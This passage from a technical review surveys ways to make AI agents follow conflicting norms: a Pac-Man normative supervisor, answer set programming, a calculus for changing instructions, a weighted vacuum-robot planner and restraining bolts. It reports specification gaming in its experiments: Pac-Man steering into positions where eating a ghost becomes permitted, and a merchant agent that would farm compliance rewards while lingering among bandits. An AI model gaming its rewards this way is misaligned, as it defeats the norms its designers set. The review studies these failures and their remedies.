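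The researchers then forbade Pac-Man to eat ghosts. This "vegan" norm takes away a large part of the possible score, which makes the game a convenient test. The agent had learned to play by trial and error, and the norm was not part of what it had learned. A separate program, the normative supervisor, enforces the norm at every step:

1. It turns the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts into facts, and adds whether the ghosts are scared.
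2. It combines these facts with the norms and with rules about which moves count as eating a ghost from those positions.
3. A theorem prover works out which of the available moves (north, south, east, west or stop) are forbidden.
4. The supervisor removes the forbidden moves, and the agent chooses the most promising of the rest.

Because ghosts move at random, the supervisor is cautious and counts a move as eating a ghost if it could bring Pac-Man into the same cell as a scared ghost. An operator can replace the norms without retraining the agent, and the supervisor keeps a log that shows which rules were in force when something went wrong.

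Neufeld and colleagues prove that the vegan norm forbids every move in only two kinds of position: when Pac-Man is caught between two scared ghosts, and when it is in a dead end with a scared ghost at the only exit. Stopping doesn't help, because a ghost might walk into Pac-Man.

The supervisor then looks for the lesser evil. For each move, it assumes that the move is obligatory, counts the rules the prover applies, and subtracts the number that are defeated to get a score. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues introduced the system in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, which describes this score as the number of norms complied with minus the number violated. The supervisor sends the highest-scoring moves to the agent, which picks the one with the highest expected reward.

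The idea of counting violations goes back to Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who discussed conflicts among the commands of the Vedas and favoured the norm that conflicts with the fewest others. It is a crude way to measure harm, because a hospital robot would treat entering an operating theatre and failing to greet a nurse as equally bad, one violation each. An operator who happened to write one prohibition as two rules would also double that prohibition's influence.

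### What the Pac-Man tests found

Neufeld and colleagues compared two trained agents. The "safe" one had learned to avoid all ghosts, and the "hungry" one had learned to eat scared ghosts for points. Each row below covers 1,000 games.

| Norms | Agent | Games won | Average score | Blue / orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | safe | 90.5% | 1,208 | 0.007 / 0.06 |
| None | hungry | 90.9% | 1,608 | 0.87 / 0.87 |
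| Vegan | safe | 91.4% | 1,217 | 0.005 / 0.015 |
| Vegan | hungry | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.023 / 0.02 |
| Vegetarian | hungry | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0 / 0.79 |
| Vegan, all-or-nothing | hungry | 91.4% | 1,232 | 0.048 / 0.049 |
| Vegan, switch | hungry | 90.6% | 1,216 | 0.025 / 0.043 |
| Vegan, cautious | hungry | 13.9% | 28 | 0 / 0 |
| Vegan, over-cautious | hungry | 0% | −175 | 0 / 0 |

The vegan norm cut the number of ghosts the hungry agent ate from about 1,740 to 43 and barely changed how often it won. Under the vegetarian norm, which protects only the blue ghost, the agent ate no blue ghosts in these games. In an earlier run of 100 games with a less well-trained agent, Pac-Man ate one blue ghost without choosing a forbidden move. Pac-Man and the ghost had moved onto a power pellet at the same moment, and the pellet made the ghost scared and therefore edible. The researchers found the cause in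 the supervisor's log and added a norm against entering such positions.

The two cautious versions extend this approach to the vegan norm by trying to prevent situations in which Pac-Man could eat a ghost. Under the cautious norms, Pac-Man may not step onto a power pellet, so the ghosts never become scared. Under the over-cautious norms, it may not enter the surrounding area either, which puts some of the food out of reach and makes winning impossible. Pac-Man ate no ghosts in either version. Under the cautious norms, it could in principle have won every game, but it won only about one in seven.

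The problem arose partly because the agent's learned policy did not account for the new norms. The policy kept recommending a route that the supervisor kept blocking. Its second choice was sometimes to stop, so the agent stood still until a ghost ate it. A delivery robot might wait outside a forbidden ward for the same reason.

The all-or-nothing and switch versions use defeaters. In the all-or-nothing version, once Pac-Man has eaten a ghost, it has permission to eat any ghost for the rest of the game. In the switch version, it has permission to eat only ghosts of the colour it has already eaten. Pac-Man violated its norms 55 times and ate 97 ghosts in the all-or-nothing version, and violated them 57 times and ate 68 ghosts in the switch version. Both violation counts are higher than under the plain vegan norm, where Pac-Man ate 43 ghosts and so committed at most 43 violations.

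According to Neufeld and colleagues, the agent collected more points from ghosts once the permission took effect, so it learned to get into positions where it couldn't avoid eating one. If so, a permission meant for the aftermath of an accident made the accident more likely. Operators who write "if you have already woken the patient, you may finish cleaning" should expect something similar from a robot that learns. The researchers suggest withholding the reward for anything that results from a violation.

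Another remedy is to use the supervisor during training. In Neufeld's approach, the supervisor penalizes the agent for each forbidden move instead of blocking it, so the agent learns a policy that takes the norms into account. In a simplified version of the game, two ways of combining the penalties with the score led to the same best policy.

These experiments barely test priorities, however, because the basic vegan norms contain only prohibitions, which never contradict each other, so the superiority relation is empty. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, create a conflict by adding a higher-ranking norm that requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100. They enforce the norms with "restraining bolts", which attach numerical punishments to violations. An agent that obeys the new norm has to break the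 vegan norm once per game. One of the two learning algorithms they tried came close to this. It failed to eat a ghost in time in about 4% of games and broke the vegan norm an average of 1.03 times per game. The other failed to eat one in time in about 41% of games and won only 18% of its games.

### Levels and weights

Answer set programming offers a finer way to choose between violations than counting broken rules. A programmer writes rules, and a solver searches for answer sets, which are collections of statements that satisfy all the rules and include nothing without support. An ordinary constraint eliminates every collection that meets its condition, while a weak constraint only imposes a penalty with a weight and a level. The solver first minimizes the total weight of the penalties at the highest level, then uses each lower level in turn to break ties.

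Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, use weak constraints to represent norms. Their programs share a core that generates candidate answer sets specifying, for each action, whether it is obligatory, whether it is forbidden and whether the agent does it. The core rules out any answer set in which an action is both obligatory and forbidden, or in which the agent neglects an obligation that the set contains. It also imposes a small penalty at level 1 for every obligation and prohibition, so that the solver doesn't add unnecessary ones.

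One of their examples is a puzzle known as Plato's dilemma. A woman has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but her child needs to go to hospital, and she cannot do both. Failing to recognize the duty to help in an emergency incurs a penalty at level 3. Failing to recognize the duty to meet the friend incurs one at level 2. If every penalty has a weight of 1, the candidates compare as follows:

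| Duty in the answer set | Level 3 | Level 2 | Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help the child | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Meet the friend | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The solver compares penalties at level 3 first, so it selects helping the child. Without an emergency, the level 3 penalty does not apply, and the solver selects meeting the friend based on the level 2 penalty. Because the two duties are on different levels, even ten dinner appointments would not outweigh the emergency.

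A designer who wants minor duties to add up against a major one has to put them on the same level. Hatschka and colleagues describe three minor obligations, each with weight k, that are together exactly as important as one major obligation with weight 3k. Suppose a hospital robot can either fetch a wheelchair, the major obligation, or deliver three newspapers, the minor ones. Fetching the wheelchair leaves the newspapers undelivered, for a penalty of k + k + k = 3k. Delivering the newspapers leaves the wheelchair unfetched, also for a penalty of 3k, so the options tie. With only two newspapers, the robot fetches the wheelchair, because the penalty is 2k instead of 3k. With four newspapers of the same weight, it delivers the newspapers. A designer who finds that last result absurd should put the wheelchair on a higher level.

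Hatschka and colleagues also give a procedure for assigning levels. The designer lists which obligations outrank which others, then puts those that outrank nothing on level 2. The designer crosses these off, puts the obligations that now outrank nothing on level 3, and so on.

The procedure is easy to follow, but it ranks norms that nobody has compared. Suppose house rule A outranks house rule B, B outranks house rule C, and no one has compared community norm D with any of them. C and D go on level 2, B on level 3 and A on level 4. D then loses every conflict with A or B, even though no one decided that it should. Defeasible deontic logic would have left those conflicts open. An open conflict may be the lesser problem, because a program can report it, while a wrong level looks the same as a right one. Hatschka and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes all obligations comparable and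 that some systems of norms may call for solutions that are not comparable.

### Why a white fence is not an exception

The all-or-nothing Pac-Man treats a violation as the start of an exception. Contrary-to-duty obligations work differently, and the standard illustration is a set of rules for holiday cottages:

- There must be no fence.
- If there is a fence, it must be white.
- If the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence.

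The third rule is an exception. A fence by the sea breaks no rule, and its colour doesn't matter. The second rule is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which tells owners who have broken the first rule how to make things less bad. It is tempting to write it as an exception as well, so that the first two rules become "no fence, unless it is white". But the number of violations then comes out differently:

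| Situation | As a contrary-to-duty obligation | As an exception |
|---|---|---|
| Inland, no fence | 0 | 0 |
| Inland, white fence | 1 | 0 |
| Inland, brown fence | 2 | 1 |
| By the sea, brown fence | 0 | 0 |

Both versions of the rules rank a white fence above a brown one, but they differ over whether an owner who has no fence may put up a white one. Rules written as an exception allow it, which greatly weakens the original duty not to have a fence. Hatschka and colleagues keep the two rules separate by giving each its own weak constraint. They have to mention the sea in both constraints, because otherwise the second rule would require a seaside fence to be white, even though the owner has done nothing wrong by having one.

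A designer could make the same mistake with the care home's rule that if a robot has entered a room uninvited, it must leave when a nurse arrives. If the designer wrote this as permission to enter provided the robot leaves when a nurse arrives, the rule would let the robot enter uninvited at any time.

Neufeld and colleagues' supervisor can handle the distinction too. In one test, they added the norm that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must do so while standing still. When every option risked eating a ghost, the supervisor still recorded a violation but recommended only stopping, because going east or west would break two norms instead of one.

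### The two supervisors compared

Hatschka and colleagues built their own Pac-Man supervisor from weak constraints and ran it for 1,000 games inside Neufeld and colleagues' software. They set their results beside the figures for the original:

| Norms | Supervisor | Games won | Average score | Blue / orange ghosts eaten per game | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | Defeasible logic | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.023 / 0.02 | 10.1 s |
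| Vegan | Weak constraints | 91.2% | 1,217 | 0.013 / 0.018 | 6.7 s |
| Vegetarian | Defeasible logic | 94% | 1,414 | 0.01 / 0.79 | 9.8 s |
| Vegetarian | Weak constraints | 90.6% | 1,366 | 0.001 / 0.788 | 6.5 s |

Hatschka and colleagues conclude that their version did better on ghosts and on speed under both sets of norms. The gain in speed is clear, but the evidence about ghosts is weaker. Under the vegan norm, the totals are 43 and 31 ghosts, a difference that could be due to chance. Under the vegetarian norm, the scores and ghost counts given for the original supervisor match those of its preliminary run, which covered only 100 games with a less well-trained agent. In the supervisor's full run of 1,000 games, Pac-Man won 89.3% and ate no blue ghosts. Compared with that run, the version with weak constraints wins slightly more games and protects the blue ghost about equally well.

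A third set of norms, "weak vegan", shows more clearly what levels can do. Pac-Man must not eat the blue ghost (level 3). It must not eat the orange ghost unless it has already eaten a ghost (level 2), and it must stop for one move after eating any ghost (level 2). When Pac-Man is trapped between the two ghosts, it should eat the orange one, because that norm has the lower level. The supervisor that counts rules would have rated the two choices equally. Over 1,000 games, Pac-Man ate about 43 orange ghosts and 2 blue ones.

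The main drawback is the size of the programs. Even "do not eat a ghost" turns into many constraints about directions and distances. Duties to maintain a condition are harder still. For example, keeping a child dry may require keeping the child indoors when rain is coming, as well as not splashing the child. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025), which also uses answer set programming to reason about penalties for breaking policies, limits the work by first determining which rules apply at each time step and then checking the agent's actions against only those rules.

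### Norms that change over time

In all these systems, someone writes the norms down before the agent starts work, but people who live with a robot will keep adding to them. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, imagine a sister who said weeks ago "Do not help me cook" and now says "Help me cook these vegetables." Their calculus takes a stream of such statements and infers what the speaker currently wants.

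It relies on a principle called deontic inheritance. Obligations pass up to more general actions: if you must help cook, you must cook. Prohibitions pass down to more specific ones: if you must not cook, you must not help cook either. When a later statement contradicts something that follows from an earlier one, the later statement wins. Three pairs of statements show the effect:

- "You cannot cook vegetables", then "You must help cook vegetables." The second statement makes an exception. Helping is now obligatory, but other ways of cooking vegetables remain forbidden.
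- "You must help cook vegetables", then "You cannot cook vegetables." The prohibition covers helping too, so it cancels the earlier obligation completely.
- "You must cook" and "You cannot cook vegetables", in either order. These do not conflict, because one can cook something else.

In cases like the third pair, people usually say that the more specific norm prevails. Olson and colleagues call that strategy a red herring. The specific norm only appears to prevail, because the two norms don't conflict. An obligation to cook was never an obligation to cook vegetables. The calculus resolves real conflicts by date.

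The argument depends on deontic inheritance, which is controversial. The principle implies that if you ought to post a letter, you ought to post it or burn it, a puzzle known as Ross's paradox. Hatschka and colleagues treat this as a fault in standard deontic logic and designed their common core to avoid it.

The second pair is also less clear than it looks, because the calculus assumes that a person who issues a broad prohibition means to withdraw every earlier, narrower instruction. That may well be true of a sister in a kitchen. But suppose a hospital tells its robots in January to take insulin to room 12, and in March not to carry medication. The calculus cancels the insulin delivery, while the maxim of specificity would keep it. The manager who wrote the March rule may have forgotten about room 12, so a robot that noticed the conflict would do best to ask.

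*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) applies a revised calculus to an agent's plans. In its example, Karli tells her agent, "Do not share my medical records." After she marries, she adds that it may tell her husband what prescriptions she takes. After she has children, she adds that it must share her health conditions with them. Each later statement makes an exception to the first. If she had given the instruction about her children before the general prohibition, the prohibition would have cancelled it.

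The designer also has to decide what the agent should assume when Karli has said nothing. Under "prohibitive closure", whatever she has not permitted is forbidden, which suits medical records. Under "permissive closure", whatever she has not forbidden is permitted, which suits walking and sitting.

The agent uses norms only to check its plans. Before carrying out a plan, it tries to prove that the person concerned permits it, and drops the plan if the proof fails. An obligation therefore has only the effect of a permission. When Karli says that the agent must tell her children about her health, the agent gains permission to tell them but no reason to bring the subject up. This is a serious gap for duties such as responding to a cry for help, where failing to act is the violation.

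The revised calculus again takes specificity into account. A permission now also covers more specific actions, so Karli's statement "You may share my medical records" also permits telling her husband about her prescriptions. But if she has ever said "Do not tell my husband what prescriptions I am taking", that prohibition stands, even if the general permission came later. A permission overrides a prohibition only if it is both more recent and at least as specific. This is a sensible way to handle private information, because disclosing it is harder to undo than withholding it.

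Olson and colleagues built the calculus into a chat agent called SocialBot and tested it on 1,536 artificial dialogues covering all combinations of the conflicts they had identified. In one, Plato tells the bot that he likes juice and soda, forbids it to share any of his drink preferences with Socrates, and then says that it may share his preference for juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the bot declines to answer, because the permission doesn't mention Socrates and so isn't narrower than the prohibition. SocialBot gave the expected answer every time, but the researchers decided which answers were correct, so the test shows only that the program follows their theory, not that people who say such things mean what the theory takes them to mean.

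So far the method handles only one person's norms at a time. Its rule that the later statement wins makes sense only when the same person made both statements. If a hospital robot applied that rule to everyone it met, a visitor could cancel one of the hospital's rules by contradicting it.

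## Weighing violations against each other: a household vacuum robot

A superiority relation specifies which of two clashing norms wins, but not by how much. A robot therefore can't use it to compare certain damage with a one-in-eight chance of injury, or a brief violation with a permanent one. Weights make such comparisons possible. Kasenberg and Scheutz based their planner on weights and tested it on a simulated vacuum robot that shares two rooms with one person.

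The person wanders between the rooms and makes messes. The robot has a battery, which it can recharge at a dock, and a stock of "health", which it cannot restore. Some messes damage the robot when it vacuums them, and some injure a person who walks in. The robot has up to four norms:

| Norm | Formula (simplified) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | G roomsClean | 1 |
| Do not talk to people while they are speaking | G (¬talk U ¬talking) | 5 |
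| Do not be damaged | G ¬robotDamaged | 200 |
| Do not injure people or let them be injured | G ¬injured | 40,000 |

The formulas are written in linear temporal logic, which adds time operators to ordinary logic. G p means that p holds now and at every later step, and p U q means that p holds until q does. F p means that p holds at some step from now on, and X p means that p holds at the next step.

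### How the planner works

Kasenberg and Scheutz started from an earlier method that finds the policy with the highest probability of satisfying a formula. That method fails when norms conflict. If the person keeps making messes, the probability that the rooms will always be clean is zero whatever the robot does, so a robot that never leaves its dock scores as well as one that vacuums all day.

The new planner lets the robot suspend a norm for one step at a time, at a cost equal to the norm's weight. It works in five stages:

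1. It translates each formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads what happens at each step and changes state accordingly. The automaton for "do not be damaged" needs only two states, "intact" and "broken". One damaging step moves it to "broken", and it never comes back.
2. It gives the robot a choice between keeping and suspending each norm at every step. If the robot suspends a norm, that automaton ignores the step and stays where it was. A robot that suspends the damage norm for one step pays 200, and the automaton remains in "intact".
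3. It combines the model of the house with all the automata. A state of this product might be "robot in Room 1, glass on the floor, damage norm intact, cleaning norm intact". An action in the product is a physical action together with a choice to keep or suspend each norm.
4. It looks for regions of the product in which the robot can remain forever while satisfying every norm, apart from the steps it has paid to suspend.
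5. It works out the cheapest way to behave inside those regions, and then the cheapest way to reach them. For this it uses value iteration, which starts with a rough estimate of the cost of each state. It repeatedly replaces each estimate with the cost of the best available action plus the discounted estimates for the states that may follow, until the figures settle.

The quantity to minimize is the expected value of

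cost = Σ γ^t × (w₁s₁(t) + w₂s₂(t) + … + wₙsₙ(t)),

where the sum runs over all steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, γ is the discount factor, wᵢ is the weight of norm i, and sᵢ(t) is 1 if the robot suspends norm i at step t and 0 if it doesn't. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, describe the same measure without automata. To find how badly a history violates a norm, one deletes steps until what remains satisfies the norm, and counts the deleted steps, discounting the later ones. The count for the cheapest set of deletions is the violation cost.

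The robot does this planning once, before it moves. After every step, it recomputes which suspensions fit its history so far with the lowest total penalty, because it may have ended up somewhere unexpected by chance.

### A puddle, broken glass and a phone call

The discount factor was 0.99 in all the tests. With only the cleaning norm, the robot vacuumed for as long as it could and then docked to recharge. Docking leaves some dirt on the floor for a while, but a robot with a flat battery could never clean it up.

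In the second test, the robot finds a puddle that would damage it but will evaporate in three steps. The penalty for waiting is 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.97, and the penalty for vacuuming is at least 200, so the robot waits. If the person makes a mess in the other room in the meantime, the robot cleans it up.

The third test replaces the puddle with broken glass, which doesn't go away on its own. Vacuuming the glass damages the robot, but the person will be injured if they enter the room while it is there, and the robot cannot warn them. At each step, the person moves to the other room with probability 0.125. Ignoring the glass for a single step therefore carries an expected penalty of at least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001. The penalty for vacuuming it up is only 200, so the robot does so despite the damage.

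In the last test, the robot can give a warning, after which the person can step around the glass safely. But the person is on the phone. It takes the robot one step to get there, and the call is still going on with probability 0.8. If the robot gives the warning and then leaves the glass where it is, the cost is

5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 3.96 + 100 = 103.96.

The first term is for interrupting the call, and the second is for leaving the floor dirty forever. Since 103.96 is less than the 200 for vacuuming, the robot interrupts the call and never cleans up the glass.

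Kasenberg (2018) reports in *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains* that the planner's behaviour matched the researchers' intuitions in every simulated setting. The first three results look right, but it is hard to believe anyone would want a vacuum cleaner that leaves broken glass on the floor permanently. That result also depends on a number that no owner would know how to choose.

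### How the phone-call result depends on the discount factor

Kasenberg and Scheutz report results only for a discount factor of 0.99. The table below was calculated for this report by putting other discount factors into the same formula. The penalty for vacuuming up the glass is 200 in every row.

| Discount factor | Interrupted call | Floor dirty forever | Total for warning and leaving the glass | Cheaper option |
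|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 3.92 | 50 | 53.92 | Warn |
| 0.99 | 3.96 | 100 | 103.96 | Warn |
| 0.995 | 3.98 | 200 | 203.98 | Vacuum |
| 0.999 | 4.00 | 1,000 | 1,004.00 | Vacuum |

The robot's choice changes at about 0.9949. At 0.995 the dirty floor alone weighs as much as the damage, and the interrupted call makes warning the person worse than vacuuming. The robot then damages itself to keep the floor clean, although a warning would have kept the person safe. Vacuuming should arguably have a weight of 201, because the floor is still dirty during the step it takes, but that changes none of the choices in the table.

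A violation counts for half as much after about 69 steps with a discount factor of 0.99, and after about 138 steps with 0.995. Few owners would have a view on which to choose. Raising the weight of the cleaning norm from 1 to 2 while keeping the discount factor at 0.99 also flips the choice, since the total becomes 203.96.

The length of a time step also affects what the robot does. If a programmer halves the step and changes the discount factor to √0.99, or about 0.99499, the robot discounts the future at the same rate over time as before. But the floor is now dirty for twice as many steps, so the total penalty for leaving it dirty rises from 100 to about 199.5. If vacuuming the glass still counts as one damaging step, the robot will vacuum it. A programmer who halves the step therefore has to halve the weights of norms that the robot violates over a period, such as cleanliness, but not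 the weights of norms that it violates in an instant.

Kasenberg and Scheutz call the discounting of future wrongs debatable, but the alternatives they consider are no better. Planning only up to a fixed date is just as short-sighted. Minimizing the average cost per step ignores temporary violations, such as injuring someone once, because any finite cost averages out to zero over an infinite future. They also acknowledge that their measure makes the badness of a violation depend mainly on how long it lasts, which is probably untrue of real moral norms. They expect that other measures could replace it.

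### Weights as prices

The weights determine how many violations of one norm equal a violation of another. Without discounting, one step of damage counts as much as 40 interrupted conversations, and one step of injury counts as much as 8,000. The robot also weighs violations by their probability. With a discount factor of 0.99, a permanently dirty floor carries a total penalty of 100, while a one-in-500 chance of injuring someone for one step carries an expected penalty of 40,000 / 500 = 80. The robot would therefore risk the injury to avoid the dirty floor, which might alarm an owner who chose 40,000 because it looked like "never".

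A weight thus works like a price, but people don't generally think of norms that way. Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine is a Price* (2000) describes day-care centres where parents often collected their children late, so a teacher had to stay behind. When the centres introduced a fine for lateness, significantly more parents came late, and lateness did not fall after the centres dropped the fine. A common explanation is that parents had felt some obligation to be punctual, but began to treat lateness as a service they could buy.

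Like those parents after the fine was introduced, the robot violates a norm whenever the benefit outweighs the penalty. The comparison is limited, because the robot has no sense of obligation for a fine to displace. The 5-unit penalty also differs from an ordinary price in that the person whose call the robot interrupts receives none of it. A designer who wants the robot to apologise afterwards needs to add a separate norm.

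The most common complaint about weights is that minor violations can add up to outweigh a major one. In this planner, discounting limits that total. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total penalty for violating the cleaning norm can never exceed 100, so it can never outweigh an injury that is certain to happen. But the limit rises as the factor approaches 1, and ten more minor norms could each add as much as 100.

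### The case for adding up

In *Comparing Harms*, the philosopher Alastair Norcross (1997) argues that enough small harms can be worse than a death, although many people feel that no number of them could be. He uses a chain of comparisons. A sprained ankle is worse than a mild headache, but it is better that one person sprains an ankle than that billions have mild headaches. Likewise, one broken ankle is better than a great many sprains. The comparisons continue up to severe mutilation, and from there to death. If "better than" carries over from each link to the next, then one death is better than some very large number of mild headaches.

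Avoiding this conclusion requires breaking the chain somewhere or denying that "better than" is transitive. The most natural place to break the chain is just below death. But then it would be worse for one person to die than for every other sentient being in the universe to be severely mutilated, and Norcross doubts that anyone seriously believes this. Norcross also points out that people sometimes favour a higher speed limit, which is slightly more convenient for many drivers but leads to a few more deaths.

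A later paper, *Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross, 1998), makes a similar case from small risks. Norcross suggests most people would agree that it is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since that would kill five people on average. Most would also accept a risk that small to avoid a day-long headache. These two judgments imply that one death is better than five million such headaches.

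*Sequential Dominance and the Anti-Aggregation Principle* (2015) argues that refusing to add up small harms can also backfire when the same choice comes up repeatedly. As an invented example, suppose a robot in a building with 1,000 residents can save one of them from a sprained ankle by sounding an alarm that makes each of the others lose a night's sleep. If the robot never adds up the lost sleep, it sounds the alarm. If this happens once for each resident, everyone avoids a sprained ankle but loses 999 nights of sleep, which they would all consider worse than the sprain.

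For a household robot, the argument from risk seems the strongest. A machine that moves around people always has some small chance of hurting one of them. If no amount of cleaning could justify that risk, the robot would have to stay in its dock. So there has to be some exchange rate, though 40,000 may be the wrong one.

### Levels of severity

A compromise is to sort norms into levels of severity and add up violations only within a level, as Hatschka and colleagues do with weak constraints. Criminal law similarly separates felonies from misdemeanours, and governments treat leaking one top-secret document as worse than leaking any number of restricted ones. Some moral philosophers also hold that enough broken legs can outweigh a death, but that no number of headaches can.

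The vacuum planner's successor has such levels. In *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* (2020), Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz give each norm a priority, which works like a level, as well as a weight. They note that very large weights could have the same effect (the next section shows how to calculate them). But separate priorities are easier to specify, and they still work when the designer doesn't know how many objects the agent will encounter.

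*Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to a shopping robot. Its owner wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but the robot can afford only one of them. One rule requires it to leave the shop with as many things as possible, and a higher-priority rule forbids it to leave with anything it hasn't bought. The robot buys the glasses and leaves the watch behind. When asked why it didn't bring everything, it replies that it would have had to break a more important rule. It can then describe the theft it would have had to commit. Such an explanation is easier to follow than a comparison of 103.96 with 200.

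Priorities would solve only part of the vacuum robot's problem. An owner could put human safety on a level of its own, so that no amount of dirt could justify a risk of injury. But cleaning, politeness and damage to the robot would presumably share the level below, where the phone-call result would be as sensitive to the discount factor as before. The difficulty about risk would also return, because the planner compares expected safety violations first. The robot would leave the floor dirty forever to reduce the chance of an injury by one in a billion. Somebody would also have to decide where to put the boundary between levels, and Norcross's chain suggests that there may be no natural place for it.

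These three planners also count violations in different units. The vacuum robot's planner counts each step spent in violation, and the shopping robot's counts each stolen object, so stealing two things is worse than stealing one. The 2020 planner records only whether the agent has violated a norm. This removes the need for a discount factor, but it would work badly for a vacuum robot, because the first crumb on the carpet would permanently violate "keep all rooms clean" and leave the robot no further reason to clean.

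### Learning weights from behaviour

An owner who can't say how serious an interrupted phone call is may still reveal it by their behaviour. In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, Kasenberg and Scheutz reverse their planner's task by inferring the norms' weights from behaviour. The learner receives a list of possible norms and some records of an agent at work. It treats every action the agent took in a situation as acceptable there. It then adjusts the weights, which must add up to 1, until an agent using those weights would behave as much like the observed agent as possible.

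They tested this on a grid of nine squares. An agent starts in the bottom-left square and ought to spend as much time as possible in the top-left one, while avoiding the square between them. Each move has a one in five chance of going astray, so even a detour risks landing on the bad square. The best route depends on the ratio of the weight for avoiding the bad square to the weight for being in the good one. Below about 1.82, the agent goes straight through the bad square. Between 1.82 and 9.5 it goes through the centre of the grid, and between 9.5 and 14 it keeps to the far side. Above 14 it gives up on the good square.

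The learner received ten runs of ten steps for each of the four kinds of behaviour. Its list of norms also included two decoys, the opposites of the real norms. The ratios below follow from the published weights.

| Route shown | True ratio | Learned ratio | Behaviour copied exactly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the bad square | 1.0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Through the centre | 3.0 | 2.1 | Yes |
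| Along the far side | 11.5 | 11.0 | Yes |
| Gives up on the good square | 15.7 | None (good square has weight 0) | No |

In the first row, the agent gave both norms equal weight, but the learner inferred half as much weight for avoiding the bad square. On this grid the error doesn't change the route, because every ratio below 1.82 produces the same one. It might change the route in a building with a shorter detour. A robot that learned its weights in one home could therefore copy its owner perfectly there but make choices in another home that the owner would reject. Kasenberg and Scheutz observe that more varied demonstrations give more accurate weights, and they suggest that a learner could also invent new dilemmas and ask people about them.

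The demonstrations came from the researchers' own planner, which, unlike people, always follows its norms as well as possible. If someone interrupts phone calls out of impatience, the learner will give very little weight to the norm against interrupting. The learner also needs a list of candidate norms. Kasenberg describes a companion method that infers a norm from behaviour by looking for a short formula that the observed agent violates less than a randomly acting one would. It finds only one norm, and in 2018 learning several norms together with their weights was still future work.

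### Why more norms make planning so slow

Both the planner and the learner take time that grows exponentially with the number of norms. The product has a separate state for every combination of automaton states, and at every step the robot chooses whether to keep or suspend each norm. For every physical action, four norms give 16 combinations of these choices, and twenty give more than a million. If each of the twenty automata has only two states, the product also has more than a million states for every state of the house.

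Kasenberg and Scheutz say that this makes the learning method impractical on real systems, and that the planner soon becomes unworkable even with a moderate number of norms. As one remedy, they suggest guessing which norms are likely to matter in a given situation and leaving out the rest. This would probably work well in a house, where the norm about phone calls doesn't matter in an empty room. But if the robot wrongly leaves out a relevant norm, it ignores that norm entirely, however large its weight.

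Weights do not always make decisions so hard to compute. Engesser and Ciabattoni consider a single choice instead of an endless sequence, and under certain conditions they can quickly convert it into a standard problem called weighted partial MaxSAT. In this problem, a solver must satisfy some logical constraints and minimize the total weight of the others it breaks. The worst cases can still take very long to solve, but programmers can use existing solvers. The main conditions for the conversion are that each norm depends only on what the agent believes and that the agent's beliefs are true. A robot with an unreliable camera would not meet the second condition.

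In another version of the example with the self-driving car, the emergency vehicle and the cyclist, the weights hardly matter. The car ought to move right if it believes an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist, and ought not to move right if it can't rule one out. The two norms never apply at the same time, so both can have a weight of 1. The designer avoids having to weigh cyclists against ambulances by writing the exception into the norm, but can do this only for foreseen conflicts.

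## Turning a strict order into weights: a merchant who must reach market by sunset

Few owners could say how many dirty floors an interrupted phone call is worth, but many could say which of two norms comes first. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025), in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, ask the designer only for that ranking. An algorithm then works out penalties that make a learning agent follow it. (MORL stands for multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to pursue several goals at once.)

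The agent is a merchant in a simple computer game. The merchant leaves home, collects wood and ore, and carries them to a market on the far side of the map. It earns points for collecting goods and for unloading them at the market. Bandits attack in dangerous areas. The merchant can fight them or hand over its goods by unloading on the spot, which loses it points.

The game comes from *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, in which Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni (2022) used it to study how far temporal logic can express norms. They proved that no formula of linear temporal logic can state an obligation itself. Denying an obligation means granting a permission, which nobody can violate, so an agent that met the obligation would make both the formula and its negation true, which is a contradiction. A formula can only describe behaviour that complies with a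 norm or violates it.

### Why the bolt punishes violations

A restraining bolt is a list of temporal-logic formulas, each with a reward that the agent receives for satisfying it, in addition to its task rewards. Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues introduced the technique in 2019 and named it after the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*.

*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) shows that rewarding compliance can backfire. A merchant complies with "do not take wood from trees" at every step when it isn't taking wood, even if it does nothing useful. In the paper's example, the map has one dangerous area, one tree and one rock. The merchant earns 50 points for collecting each resource and 100 for selling it, and the discount factor is 0.9.

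The wood is worth 50 points at once and 100 points six steps later, or 50 + 100 × 0.9⁶ = 103.1 in total. A reward for complying must exceed this total, or the merchant will take the wood. No such reward works, because above 60.0 per step the merchant does better by lingering among the bandits, collecting the reward for leaving trees alone until its injuries end the game.

A normative restraining bolt therefore attaches a penalty to each violation instead. Lingering then earns nothing, and any penalty above 103.1 works in the example. The formulas describe violations:

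- Entering a dangerous area: F atDanger.
- Missing the market: F (atHome ∧ (¬atMarket U sundown)). At some point the merchant is at home, and from then until sundown it is never at the market.

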